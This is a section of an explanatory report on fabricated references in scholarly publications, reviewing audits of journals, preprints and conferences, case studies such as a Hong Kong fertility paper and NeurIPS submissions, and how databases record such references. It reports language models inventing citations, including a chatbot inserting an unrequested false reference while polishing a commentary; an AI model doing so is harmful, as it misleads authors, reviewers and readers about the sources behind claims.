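### Smaller audits with human checking

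Several teams used software to narrow down the candidates and then had people check them.

Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference screening to publishers. Grounded AI drew a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, including book chapters and conference papers, with equal numbers per month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Its software gave each publication a risk score based on how many references had major problems and how closely those problems resembled the errors in 20,000 papers that the company had generated with two AI models.

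*Nature*'s journalists then checked the 100 publications with the highest scores. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22 the suspicious references were real, and in 13 the journalists could not tell. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 90,000 to 145,000. The true figure for the sample is probably above 65, because a few hundred more publications had some risk of containing such references and nobody checked them by hand. Extending the estimate to all publishers is more speculative, because the five in the sample are large and have more resources for checking references than small publishers do.

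Computer-science conferences have received the most attention. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. To keep the work manageable, they screened only references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, then checked the candidates by hand and stopped at the first fabricated reference in each paper. The number of papers found to contain a fabricated reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six meetings, the share was 3.7%.

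The software flagged 1,035 papers from 2024, but a hand check found a fabricated reference in only 20 of them. Most of the other flags came from errors in reading the PDF files or from overly strict title matching. Without the hand check, the reported rate for 2024 would have been 14%, about fifty times the confirmed figure.

Xu and colleagues, whose benchmark of 13 models appeared earlier, also audited 56,381 papers from eight machine learning and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references because the closest title it found was too different from the one cited. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the flagged references and found that more than half were real academic works. They judged 739 invalid, of which 136 cited real works but contained errors and 603 were untraceable. The share of papers with at least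 one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

More than half of the 2025 figure was thus already present in earlier years. Subtracting the earlier average leaves an increase in 2025 of 0.72% of 14,607 papers, or about 105 papers. One earlier case is a 2022 USENIX Security paper, published before ChatGPT was released, which cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper. Xu and colleagues searched that conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper.

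Xu and colleagues also checked 400 references that their software had accepted and found no invalid ones. But that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, which would be more than 16,000 of the 2.2 million references. The 739 could therefore be a small part of the total.

In September 2026, *Testing Our Foundations* extended these counts to computing education research. Manual checks of 464 candidate references confirmed 30 fabricated ones in 14 papers, all from the most recent years. At SIGCSE TS, a large conference in the field, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

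None of these audits covers papers published after early 2026, so it is unknown whether the rate kept rising through the rest of the year. The *Lancet* data end in February, and the audits published in the autumn examined older papers.

### Wrong authors on real titles

The highest figures come from *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), an audit that counts a reference as hallucinated if the work does not exist or if its author list is substantially wrong. It ignores wrong years, wrong venues and small variations in names. The audit used software to check the accepted papers of three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and of USENIX Security. Usually less than 1% of the references failed the check, but in 2025 roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security contained at least two references that were probably hallucinated.

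This is far more than other audits of similar papers found. In the study by Xu and colleagues, which compared only titles, 1.61% of the 2025 papers had at least one invalid reference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes a scan of 4,841 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 by GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software. After people verified what its tool flagged, GPTZero reported 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned.

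Author lists probably explain part of the difference. In the test of 26 models described earlier, Topaz and colleagues found that when models name a real biomedical paper, they often get the title right and the co-authors wrong. A title search would not catch this error. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example of a reference with the title and conference of a real paper but the wrong name for every author. The people listed are all prominent in computing education, but they wrote no paper together that year.

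Zhao and colleagues consider references with real titles but wrong details minor compared with the totals they report. Russinovich and colleagues' result suggests that such references may outnumber those with wholly invented titles, at least at some conferences. But the definition cannot explain everything, because GPTZero also looks for authors with no connection to the cited work. The two tools search different sources, and GPTZero reported only what its staff had confirmed.

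If an entry's title leads to a real paper, an editor can correct the author list, so under the repair test the entry is a reference error rather than a fabrication. The title-only counts are more relevant to how many readers will search for a paper in vain. The broader counts better show how often authors paste in references without checking them, although wrong author lists can also come from faulty database records.

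| Audit | Papers examined | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million in four archives, 2020 to August 2025 | Rise in titles that no search could match | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |
| *Lancet* audit | 2.5 million in PubMed Central, 2023 to February 2026 | Reference with a PubMed identifier and a title found in none of four databases | 1 paper in 458 in 2025; 1 in 277 in early 2026 |
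| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 from five publishers, 2025 | Work that a hand search could not find | 1.6% of publications |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 from eight computing conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Title untraceable or badly wrong after a hand search | 0.89% of papers in 2020–2024; 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from three language-processing conferences, 2024 and 2025 | No such work, or at least two main details wrong | 0.28% of papers in 2024; 2.59% in 2025 |
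| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (GPTZero's data) | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | Unverifiable reference, confirmed by staff | 1.1% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers from four computing conferences | No such work, or a substantially wrong author list | About 5% of 2025 papers at two conferences have two or more |
| İlter | 50 arXiv surveys, September 2025 to January 2026 | No matching work after a hand review | 0.14% of references |

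### How 17.0% became 0.14%

İlter's audit shows that an automatic count can be badly wrong. In January 2026, the first version of the preprint reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 recent surveys about language models could not be traced. It called this the "Phantom Rate" and described it as a stable "equilibrium of decay" in the literature. A reader, Rafał Wrona, asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures. İlter re-examined the data and, in November, replaced the preprint with a version that withdraws the figure and most of the claims based on it.

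The original software extracted references from PDF files and often lost the spaces between words, so that a DOI ran into whatever came next. İlter's pattern for recognising DOIs accepted the extra letters. In one case, the software looked up a DOI with "URLhttps" and a second web address attached to its end. The lookup failed, and the software recorded the DOI as hallucinated. Of 154 supposedly broken links, 116 had extra text attached and 33 were cut short.

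The software had also found no references in 16 of the 50 papers, so the results described only 34. Some of the statistics for individual papers could not be reproduced from the archived data. The first version also gave the study period as 16 months and inferred stability from a flat trend over that time, but the papers had all appeared within four and a half months.

For the second version, İlter extracted 9,281 references from the LaTeX source files of all 50 papers, compared with 5,514 strings of text the first time. Software confirmed 93.1% of these references. İlter reviewed the doubtful ones with the help of Anthropic's Claude and arrived at the figure mentioned earlier of 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

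Tracing the original 939 "phantoms" back to the source files showed that none was fabricated. Software confirmed 652 as the works that the papers had cited. Another 208 matched no reference and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines. The remaining 79 were real works with faulty details, non-academic sources, entries the software could not check, or references that a manual review cleared. The first version had therefore missed all 13 fabricated references, nine of which were in papers where it had read no references.

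Automatic checks also did poorly in the second version. They produced 49 candidates, but only five were among the 13. The checks missed the other eight because their titles were close enough to those of real works to pass as partial matches. Reference checkers generally have this weakness with chimeric references.

İlter gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%, which is below the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. But the interval assumes that references are independent of each other, and 11 of the 13 fabricated references came from two papers. One more or one fewer such paper in the sample would have changed the rate considerably, so the two estimates conflict less than they appear to. The rate is much higher when counted by paper, since four of the 50 surveys (8%) contained a fabricated reference. Surveys have more chances to include one because their reference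 lists are very long, averaging about 186 entries here.

The correction undermines some of the other audits more than others. Zhao and colleagues also extracted some references from PDFs, but extraction errors that were just as common in 2021 are part of their baseline, so they don't add to the excess. Sakai and colleagues used PDFs too, but confirmed every case by hand. Extraction errors are most likely to distort counts that use PDF text, have no earlier period for comparison and include the software's flags without a manual check.

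### Is AI the cause?

Timing is the main evidence. In all four of Zhao's datasets, the unmatched rate was fairly stable through late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. The *Lancet* audit found the same turning point. In the conference papers that Xu and colleagues examined, the increase came in 2025, which roughly fits because conference papers appear months after submission.

Publication delays cannot account for most of the gap between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the rise in fabricated references in mid-2024. Topaz's team argues that papers written with language models would begin to appear in PubMed Central from mid-2024 because journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, but 200 days after November 2022 is June 2023. Preprints, which don't wait for a journal, also show the rise in mid-2024. Either researchers took more than a year to start relying on models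 for references, or the tools changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest the tools changed, pointing to AI search and research assistants that assemble references automatically. No audit has tested this directly.

A second kind of evidence comes from comparing fields. Zhao and colleagues ran AI-text detection software on about 127,000 arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more AI-written text had higher rates of fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.44, or 0.36 using a different detection method. The higher figure means that AI writing accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers showed the same relationship. But they ran the software only on abstracts, and an author can polish an abstract with a model while choosing every reference personally. Authors in a hurry might also use models more and check references less, which would explain some of the correlation.

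Some entries contain more direct clues to their origin. Sakai and colleagues found a reference to a preprint numbered 2402.12345, which looks like a placeholder, and another that described a 2024 paper as "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024". One of İlter's 13 entries listed an author called "The AI Guy". In the same paper, two invented co-authors appeared together in two different entries, which is unlikely to result from independent human errors. İlter does not attribute the entries to a model, because faulty reference software or an author's memory could cause some of the same errors. Nick Morley, a co-founder of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that the problems of 2025 differ in kind from those his team saw before language models became widespread.

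The strongest alternative explanation is paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent or low-quality papers and sell authorship. Topaz's team found a possible example in one surgical journal, where the same two people were core authors on 11 papers in 2025. The papers covered subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria, and contained 15 fabricated references in total.

This explanation is compatible with Zhao's finding that fabricated references are thinly spread. The finding is evidence against fabrication being concentrated in a few papers with wholly invented reference lists, but the 11 surgical papers, like most affected papers, averaged only one or two fabricated references each. Data on authors are also ambiguous. Last authors on papers with fabricated references had published 27% to 73% less before 2023 than those on comparable papers, depending on the archive,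 and had largely caught up by 2025. Zhao and colleagues infer that language models let inexperienced researchers write more, but customers of a paper mill might show the same sudden increase.

Paper mills and AI can both contribute to the same fabricated reference, because a mill can use a language model. The mill would then have produced the paper that contained the false reference the model generated.

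Changes in indexing are a weaker explanation for the increase. Topaz's team mentions that PubMed Central's rate of fabricated references could have risen because it started to admit worse journals, even if no journal had changed. But that could not have caused the increases on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, or at long-established conferences. Zhao and colleagues also excluded the preprints that PubMed Central had recently begun to include.

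Language models are therefore very probably the main reason for the increase, although they cannot explain the untraceable references that existed before them. The shares due to ordinary authors who did not check a model's suggestions and to organised fraud are much less certain. Naddaf and Quill say it is unclear how much fabricated papers contribute, and none of the audits investigated how the affected papers were written.

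## How fabricated references get past authors, moderators and reviewers

The audits counted fabricated references that no author, moderator, editor or reviewer had stopped. Individual cases and a survey of researchers give some idea of how they got through.

### The false reference in Topaz's draft

Maxim Topaz started the *Lancet* audit after an AI tool added a false reference to his own work. He told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview for a Chinese business newspaper, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Topaz studies AI and knew that chatbots invent sources, so he checked all the references. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned one that the chatbot had inserted. "I was mortified," Topaz told CBS News, which reports that the reference had already passed several layers of peer review.

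Topaz had asked the tool to help with the writing, not to find sources. Neither account gives the exact order of events, but the tool may have added the reference after he checked the list. Each later pass through a chatbot can change a list that the author has already checked.

We know about this reference only because Topaz chose to talk about it. When an editor catches a false reference before publication, there is usually no public record, so we can learn from published cases how checks fail but not how often they succeed.

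### The Hong Kong fertility paper

In October 2025, *China Population and Development Studies* published "Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong", a paper by a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong. Paul Yip, a professor and associate dean at the university, was the corresponding author, who deals with the journal for all the authors. The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025) reported that at least 20 of the 61 references appeared not to exist. The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation* reported that up to 24 could not be verified.

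After the allegations spread online, Yip apologised and said that the student had used AI to help with the references and had failed to verify them, according to a news report reposted by Engineering Review. Yip also said that he learned of the problem only from the allegations, so he had put his name to a paper without noticing that about a third of its sources did not exist. Co-authors often divide the work, and someone who did not compile the reference list may assume that whoever did also checked it.

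Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) noted that the journal at first defended the paper and that Yip said its content was not fabricated. Any statement that relied on the false references lost its support, though this does not show that the population data were false. On 17 December the university confirmed that AI had generated non-existent references, and Yip stepped down as associate dean, according to RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025). The Standard's *HKU professor steps down after probe finds AI generated fake references* reports that he applied to retract the paper and that the student faced disciplinary proceedings.

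Robert Davison, a journal editor at City University in Hong Kong, told The Star that journals' AI policies depend on editors, who must carefully verify reference lists. That safeguard is weaker when the editors are also the authors.

### An editorial by a journal's own editors

In May 2026, the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial about attacks on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references described articles that do not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. Many of the editorial's Google Scholar links led to a page saying the article could not be found.

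One entry credited John Skrentny of the University of California, San Diego, with a 2025 article in the *Journal of Higher Education*. Skrentny told Retraction Watch that he did not write it and had never submitted anything to that journal. Another entry credited Brendan Cantwell of Michigan State University with a paper on academic freedom that does not exist. A third gave the correct title of an article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but listed four other people as its authors.

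The editorial also paraphrased a passage from Baak's real article and attributed it to the invented Cantwell paper. Correcting the reference list alone would not have fixed this, because the text credited the wrong people. The paraphrase suggests that whoever or whatever drafted the passage had access to Baak's text, so the false reference did not come from a lack of real sources.

One of the editors, Steve Lambert, said he could not comment while the publisher, Taylor & Francis, was investigating, and the other two authors did not reply to Retraction Watch. The publisher asked the authors for details to verify the references. Their answers did not resolve its concerns, and it retracted the editorial on 12 November, as Retraction Watch later reported. AI was likely used, but this is unconfirmed because none of the three has publicly explained where the references came from.

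Scholars such as Skrentny can immediately recognise a false reference to themselves, but they may never hear of it. Sarah Richardson did hear of one, because the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed her in March 2026 about a hallucinated reference involving her work. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the message surprised her, although she had already seen invented references in her students' work.

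### "John Doe and Jane Smith" at NeurIPS

A reviewer could spot some false references without looking anything up. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list several in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. A paper on a simulator called SimWorld credited "John Doe and Jane Smith" with a preprint about a web-browsing agent, numbered 2401.00001. The title belongs to a real paper by other people, and the number belongs to a different paper. Strictly speaking, this is a reference error, since an editor could correct it.

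A related paper on robot navigation cited "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a note that the web address or preprint number still needed updating. Another gave three preprint numbers ending in "XXXX". A third combined the title of a paper about predicting ad clicks with the author list, conference and year of one of the most famous papers in machine learning. A language model could have written these entries, but some may be an author's own placeholders.

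According to Shmatko and colleagues, at least three reviewers assessed each NeurIPS paper, and evidently none of them got the fabricated references removed. Submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, from 9,467 to 21,575, so reviewers were less experienced and had less time for each paper. GPTZero sells software for finding such references, so it has an interest in presenting reviewers as overwhelmed. But the references are public, and readers can recognize a placeholder author name such as "Firstname Lastname" without the software.

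### Reviewers and convincing fabrications

A reviewer could not have caught the fabrications in the surgical paper mentioned earlier just by reading its reference list. Of the 30 references that Topaz's team checked, 18 were fabricated but named real specialists. Topaz told Lin that the dates of the false references clustered in 2023 and 2024, so the list would have looked like up-to-date work by known experts. The paper appeared in an open-access oncology journal, and the team's software found the mismatches only after publication. The authors have not given a public explanation, and Topaz has not named the paper.

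Well-known names may make a reference more convincing, because a reviewer who recognises a name has less reason to look up the title. Zhao and colleagues matched the authors listed in arXiv papers' references to real researchers where they could. Researchers credited in fabricated references had 68.8% more publications than those credited in comparable genuine ones.

Someone who needs the cited article will notice that it is missing. At the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, a colleague asked the librarian Jessica Waite for two articles cited in a paper on mental health after bowel surgery, published in the Springer Nature journal *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*. Retraction Watch reported that Waite looked in the journal issues where the two articles should have been and found different articles there. Her check required no expertise in surgery. Of the paper's 14 references, 12 turned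 out not to exist.

### What researchers say they check

Xu and colleagues, who audited computing conferences, also surveyed researchers about their citation habits. They posted a link to the survey on social media and emailed 300 people chosen at random from the programme committees and author lists of leading conferences. They received 97 responses and excluded three people who said both that they often copied reference records without checking them and that they carefully verified every field. The remaining 94 worked mainly in AI and computer security. Thirteen were undergraduates, and 14 had never published a peer-reviewed paper.

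The survey's best-known figure, 41.5%, is the share of respondents who said they had ever copied a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking its content. Of the 94 respondents, 26 said "rarely" and 13 said "often". The figure therefore includes people who may have done it only once, and 14 of the 94 had published nothing. The question did not mention AI. An entry copied from a publisher's site usually describes a real work, so this habit probably passes on many more errors in references to real works than fabricated references.

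Of the 75 respondents who use AI tools, 65 said they always look up a reference from an AI tool, even if it seems perfect. When a reference comes with a broken link or DOI, 45 assume that the work exists and search for it by hand, while 24 discard it. Two said they keep the reference and delete the DOI, which removes the easiest way for a reviewer to spot the problem.

Only 30 people answered the questions for reviewers. Seven said they check the reference list carefully, 18 skim it and five do not check it at all. The paper's figure of 76.7% who do not thoroughly check references combines the last two groups. Even if the 30 were a random sample of reviewers, the true share could be between about 59% and 88%.

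Of the 30 reviewers, 28 said they check the reference list for important related work that is missing, while about ten check whether the cited papers exist. Only two frequently click on DOIs to find out. Twenty-four had never suspected a submission of containing fake references. This fits the NeurIPS cases, where the odd entries would have been easy to see but reviewers may not have been looking for them.

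The survey's sample is small and self-selected, and people tend to overstate their diligence. Researchers who worry about fake references may have been more likely to respond. The survey is useful for showing which habits exist, but not for estimating how common they are across science. Xu and colleagues also write that participants who used AI inserted invalid references at significantly higher rates, but none of the survey's 40 questions measured this, so the data they present don't support the claim.

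86 of the 94 respondents said authors are primarily responsible for verifying references. That is a reasonable ethical rule but a weak safeguard, because it leaves the check to the people who have already missed the problem.

### How many pass arXiv's moderation

arXiv's moderators may notice something suspicious in a title or abstract and then open the paper, or software may flag a submission for features such as an unusual bibliography or text laid out like bullet points. A human moderator makes the final decision. Nobody routinely looks up the references.

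Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected between January 2022 and August 2025, containing about 1.06 million references. By the end of that period, they estimate, 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. They conclude that 78.8% of fabricated references pass moderation. They do not spell out the calculation, but it is presumably

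$$\text{share passing} = \frac{F_a}{F_a + F_r}$$

where F<sub>a</sub> is the number of fabricated references in accepted submissions and F<sub>r</sub> the number in rejected ones.

The published figures allow a rough check. Accepted papers in August 2025 contained an estimated 3,353 fabricated references. If those were 78.8% of the total, rejected submissions contained about 900. If 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were fabricated, those 900 would come from about 41,000 references, or 1,200 submissions of average length. arXiv rejected an average of about 700 submissions a month over the whole period, and the number was rising quickly, so 1,200 is plausible.

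On the same figures, rejected submissions contained less than 5% of all submitted references but about 21% of the fabricated ones. Moderation therefore blocks fabricated references much more often than other references, even though moderators are not looking for them, probably because submissions that contain them often have other faults. In *Five articles with fake references found in the British Educational Research Journal*, Stephen Vainker similarly argues that authors who have not checked their references have probably made other obvious mistakes, though Vainker does not expect editors to check every reference.

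The 78.8% covers only manuscripts submitted to arXiv, so it leaves out the references that authors caught in their drafts, which could be most of those that models invent. Authors can also post a rejected manuscript elsewhere or send it to a journal, so its fabricated references may still be published. The researchers used different software to extract references from rejected submissions than from accepted ones. In a test on 2,201 papers, the two methods agreed on about 85% to 94% of the references, so extraction errors could account for some of the difference in rates.

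### How many survive from preprint to journal

To see whether journals remove fabricated references, Zhao and colleagues followed preprints from bioRxiv into print:

| Step | Preprints |
|---|---|
| bioRxiv preprints examined | 261,928 |
| With at least one unmatched reference | 9,245 |
| Published elsewhere by December 2025 | 3,992 |
| Available in PubMed Central's open-access collection | 2,241 |

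For the last group, they compared titles to check whether each unmatched reference was still in the published version. They then used the probability of fabrication described earlier to estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

The 85.3% survival rate covers only manuscripts that journals published. The other 5,253 preprints had not appeared anywhere else by December 2025. Some were probably still under review, and others may never have been submitted. Journals may also have rejected some because a reviewer noticed the fabricated references, but those rejections would not lower the rate because it leaves out unpublished papers.

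If fabricated references were spread evenly over the 9,245 preprints and the 2,241 were typical of all published ones, about 37% of the fabricated references would have reached a journal by the end of 2025 (43% of the preprints, multiplied by 85.3%). The true figure may be lower, because fabricated references are most common in recent preprints, which have had the least time to get through review. All the fabricated references remain public on bioRxiv.

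The 14.7% that disappeared were not necessarily caught by checks either. Authors also drop genuine references when they revise papers in response to reviewers. Crediting reviewers with the removals would require showing that fabricated references disappear more often than genuine ones in the same papers. The method also misses any fabricated references that authors added during revision.

### Which papers and authors are affected

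In all four archives that Zhao and colleagues studied, papers by single authors and small teams had higher rates of fabricated references than papers by large teams. With more co-authors, someone may be more likely to notice a reference they do not recognise. But team size also varies by field, and the comparison adjusts only for each archive's overall rate, so differences between fields could explain part of the pattern.

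As the previous section noted, last authors of affected papers had published less before 2023 than those of comparable papers, and were more likely to have published nothing at all. People who know a literature well are more likely to notice a paper they have never heard of. Authors who publish a lot have more papers that could end up in the control group, which could bias the comparison, so Zhao and colleagues repeated it with controls who had published the same number of papers in the year in question. The gap remained, but it is an average, and Topaz and Yip, both experienced researchers, are exceptions.

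Topaz's team found 57% more fabricated references per review article than per paper of other types. Topaz told Lin that reviews have longer reference lists and that researchers often use AI to summarise a large literature. The longer lists alone might account for the difference, because the rate is per paper. If reviews cite at least 57% more works than other papers, which seems likely, a reference in a review is no more likely to be fabricated than one in another paper. Topaz is more concerned that other researchers build on reviews and that clinical guidelines may eventually rely on them.

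A journal's prestige offers limited protection against fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues sorted biomedical journals into ten groups by how often their papers rank among the most-cited tenth in their field and year. The lowest group had a markedly higher rate of fabricated references than the rest, and the highest group had a markedly lower one. In the middle groups, the rate varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear trend.

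### Why most affected papers have only one or two

The Hong Kong, oncology and bowel-surgery papers had unusually many false references, which is partly why people noticed them. Most affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two such references. Xu and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten affected conference papers had only one invalid reference, and none had more than nine.

Ordinary use of AI would produce this pattern. If an author finds 30 references and takes ten more from a model that fabricates one in ten, about one of the paper's 40 references will be fabricated. Authors who check some of the model's suggestions will remove some fabrications and miss others. Manuscripts with many fabrications are also more likely to have other faults and be rejected.

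In İlter's audit of 50 surveys, 11 of the 13 fabricated references came from two surveys. İlter concludes that reference problems cluster within papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe the contamination as diffuse. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Zhao and colleagues measure the proportion of each paper's references that are unmatched. İlter's worst paper had seven fabricated references among 336, or about 2%, so on their measure it would be lightly affected.

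Fabricated references also cluster in the *Lancet* data. If the 4,046 fabricated references had been distributed at random among the 2.5 million papers, nearly every affected paper would have had one, and only about three would have had two. Instead, they were in 2,810 papers, an average of 1.4 each. In İlter's much smaller sample, a random distribution would have put the 13 fabricated references in about 11 papers, but they were in four. So most affected papers have few fabricated references, but a paper with one is far more likely than other papers to have another.

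Few papers are badly affected, though SSRN is a partial exception. The share of its papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 2.0 percentage points over the study period, compared with 0.1 points on arXiv. Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that a few bad papers cause the problem. Their data support that conclusion for the other three archives, but heavily affected papers are a substantial part of the problem on SSRN.

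Counts per paper are also probably too low, because the *Lancet* audit covered only part of each reference list and Sakai and colleagues stopped at the first fabrication. Someone who finds one fabricated reference therefore has good reason to check the rest of the list. In the case of the bowel-surgery paper, a request for two missing articles led to the discovery of 12 fabricated references.

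## How databases record and spread fabricated references

A database that tries to match a fabricated reference to a known work should find no match, because the cited work does not exist. OpenAlex then drops the reference. Crossref, Scopus and Web of Science keep it where few readers will see it, and Google Scholar may list the invented work among its ordinary search results.

### What Crossref keeps

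According to Crossref's *References*, publishers can choose to include a paper's reference list when they register the paper with Crossref. For each cited work, they can give the DOI, fill in separate fields such as the first author, journal, volume, first page and year, or paste in the whole reference as text. The fields are optional, so a reference can reach Crossref without a title.

When Crossref's software finds a match for a reference without a DOI, it adds the DOI and a tag showing that Crossref supplied it, according to Crossref's notes on citation matching. The tag is useful because the software can pick the wrong work. In *Inaccuracies in cited-by*, a discussion on Crossref's forum, a user complained that the service for retrieving citations left the tag out, so users had to make a separate request for every citing paper to find out who had supplied each DOI.

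When the software finds no match, it stores the reference and tries again later, according to Crossref's *Retrieving identifiers for deposited references*. Isaac Farley of Crossref put the interval at about a year in *Linking references of a publication to other publications*, another forum discussion. Retrying makes sense for real works, because publishers may register older ones late. A fabricated reference stays in the citing paper's record. Crossref does not create a record for the cited work, since that is up to the work's publisher.

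Unmatched references are too common to serve as a warning of fabrication. Guenci, Heibi and colleagues (2025), in *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata*, report that more than 698 million of Crossref's 1.8 billion references, about 39%, have no DOI. Many cite works that no publisher has registered with Crossref, and others contain a small mistake. A user on the forum asked Farley about a reference to a 1986 article by K. R. French, which gave the journal as the *Journal of Finance* instead of the *Journal of Financial Economics*. Farley corrected the name and immediately got a match. Until then, nothing in Crossref's data distinguished this reference from an invented one.

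Some fabricated references carry the DOI of a real paper. Crossref counts citations using the DOIs that publishers deposit, and OpenAlex also first tries to match references by DOI, calling this method "highly reliable". That is true for genuine references, but Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o often gave fabricated references the DOIs of real, unrelated articles. If a publisher deposits such a DOI without checking it, the unrelated article will presumably gain a citation. The fabricated reference will then look like a successful match, so a search of only the unmatched references will miss it.

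### Databases that drop or hide unmatched references

OpenAlex takes reference lists from Crossref, PubMed and similar sources, and can also extract them from the PDFs of open-access papers. It matches each reference to a work it already holds, by DOI if there is one and otherwise by the remaining details. According to OpenAlex's *Citations*, the database drops references to works it does not know, so an invented work gets no entry and a paper's reference list can be shorter in OpenAlex than in print. Researchers looking for fabricated references need the original lists, because OpenAlex has already removed most of the fabricated ones.

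Semantic Scholar seems to work similarly. Tay observes that both services appear to display only references they can match to an indexed work, and that neither creates citation-only records. He considers this an important safeguard, but it depends on how strictly they match. If the matching is loose, the software can link a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title or author. The invented work still has no entry, but the real paper gains a false citation. With strict matching, real papers lose citations when an author makes a small mistake, as the French example shows.

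When a paper indexed in Scopus cites a work that Scopus does not index, or gives details too incomplete or inaccurate to match with certainty, Scopus records the reference as a "secondary document". According to Elsevier's help page *What are Scopus secondary documents?*, users must click a separate link above their search results to see these entries, and cannot open the documents or read an abstract. An invented work can therefore have an entry in Scopus, but it will not appear in normal search results.

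Web of Science makes a similar separation. Works it indexes have a full record, and its standard citation reports cover only these, according to Clarivate's *Citation Reports*. Users can find other cited works through Cited Reference Search, which Clarivate advertises as covering all of the more than one billion cited references, whether or not the cited work is indexed. Since 2012, references to items outside the index have included the full title and all the authors as published, according to a Clarivate user guide (2021), so a fabricated reference would appear with its full invented title and all its invented authors.

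| Database | What it does with an unmatched reference | Entry for the invented work? |
|---|---|---|
| Crossref | Stores it in the citing paper's record and retries the match | No |
| OpenAlex | Drops it | No |
| Semantic Scholar | Appears not to display it | Apparently not |
| Scopus | Keeps it as a secondary document | Yes, outside the normal results |
| Web of Science | Keeps it for Cited Reference Search | Yes, outside the normal results |
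| Google Scholar | May create a citation-only record | Yes, among the normal results |

### Citation-only records in Google Scholar

Google Scholar puts a "citation" label on works that other papers cite but that it has not found online. These works appear in search results unless the user unticks a box. A typical record shows the title and the number of papers that cite the work, but no link or abstract, because Google Scholar has never had access to the document. It takes the details from the citing papers' references, so the record is only as accurate as those references.

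Google Scholar adds the label "[CITATION]" to records of works that it has found only in other works' references. These records are usually useful, because many books, older printed works and computer programs are not online in a form that Google Scholar can index, and their citations would otherwise disappear. Anne-Wil Harzing, a management scholar who develops the citation-analysis program Publish or Perish, notes in *Google Scholar: Stray citations* that the program and one of her own research monographs both carry the label. Other records duplicate real papers because someone misspelt an author's name or Google Scholar's software misread a reference. A reader therefore can't tell from the label whether a record describes a real book, a misspelt reference to a real article or an invented work.

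According to its guidance for publishers, Google Scholar gives citation counts an important role in ranking search results. If this also applies to citation-only records, an invented work will become easier to find each time another paper cites it. These records are also awkward to correct, because Google Scholar tells users who find a mistake to contact the website that the record came from. An invented article has no website of its own, so users can only contact the sites of the papers that cite it.

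Google has not published how many papers must cite a work before Google Scholar creates a record for it. Tay suspects a threshold, such as several papers citing the same work, but Zhao and colleagues designed their audit on the assumption that one citing paper could be enough for a fabricated reference to appear.

### A phantom from a formatting guide

The best-documented fabricated reference from before AI chatbots is "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton in the *Journal of Science Communications* in 2000. Elsevier made it up to show authors how to format a reference. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor in the Netherlands, noticed it in a journal's instructions because he once had a colleague called John van de Geer. He could not find the article. A journal with nearly the same name existed, but it started only in 2002,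 and the reference gave the volume as 163.

Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found 398 papers in Web of Science that cited an invented article. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and almost two-thirds of those had appeared in Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings. Harzing traced the citations to a template that one conference gave its authors. The template was a complete sample paper for them to overwrite, and its reference list included the invented article, which some authors evidently left in. Fewer than one in 200 of Procedia's nearly 85,000 papers contained the mistake, but that was enough to produce hundreds of citations.

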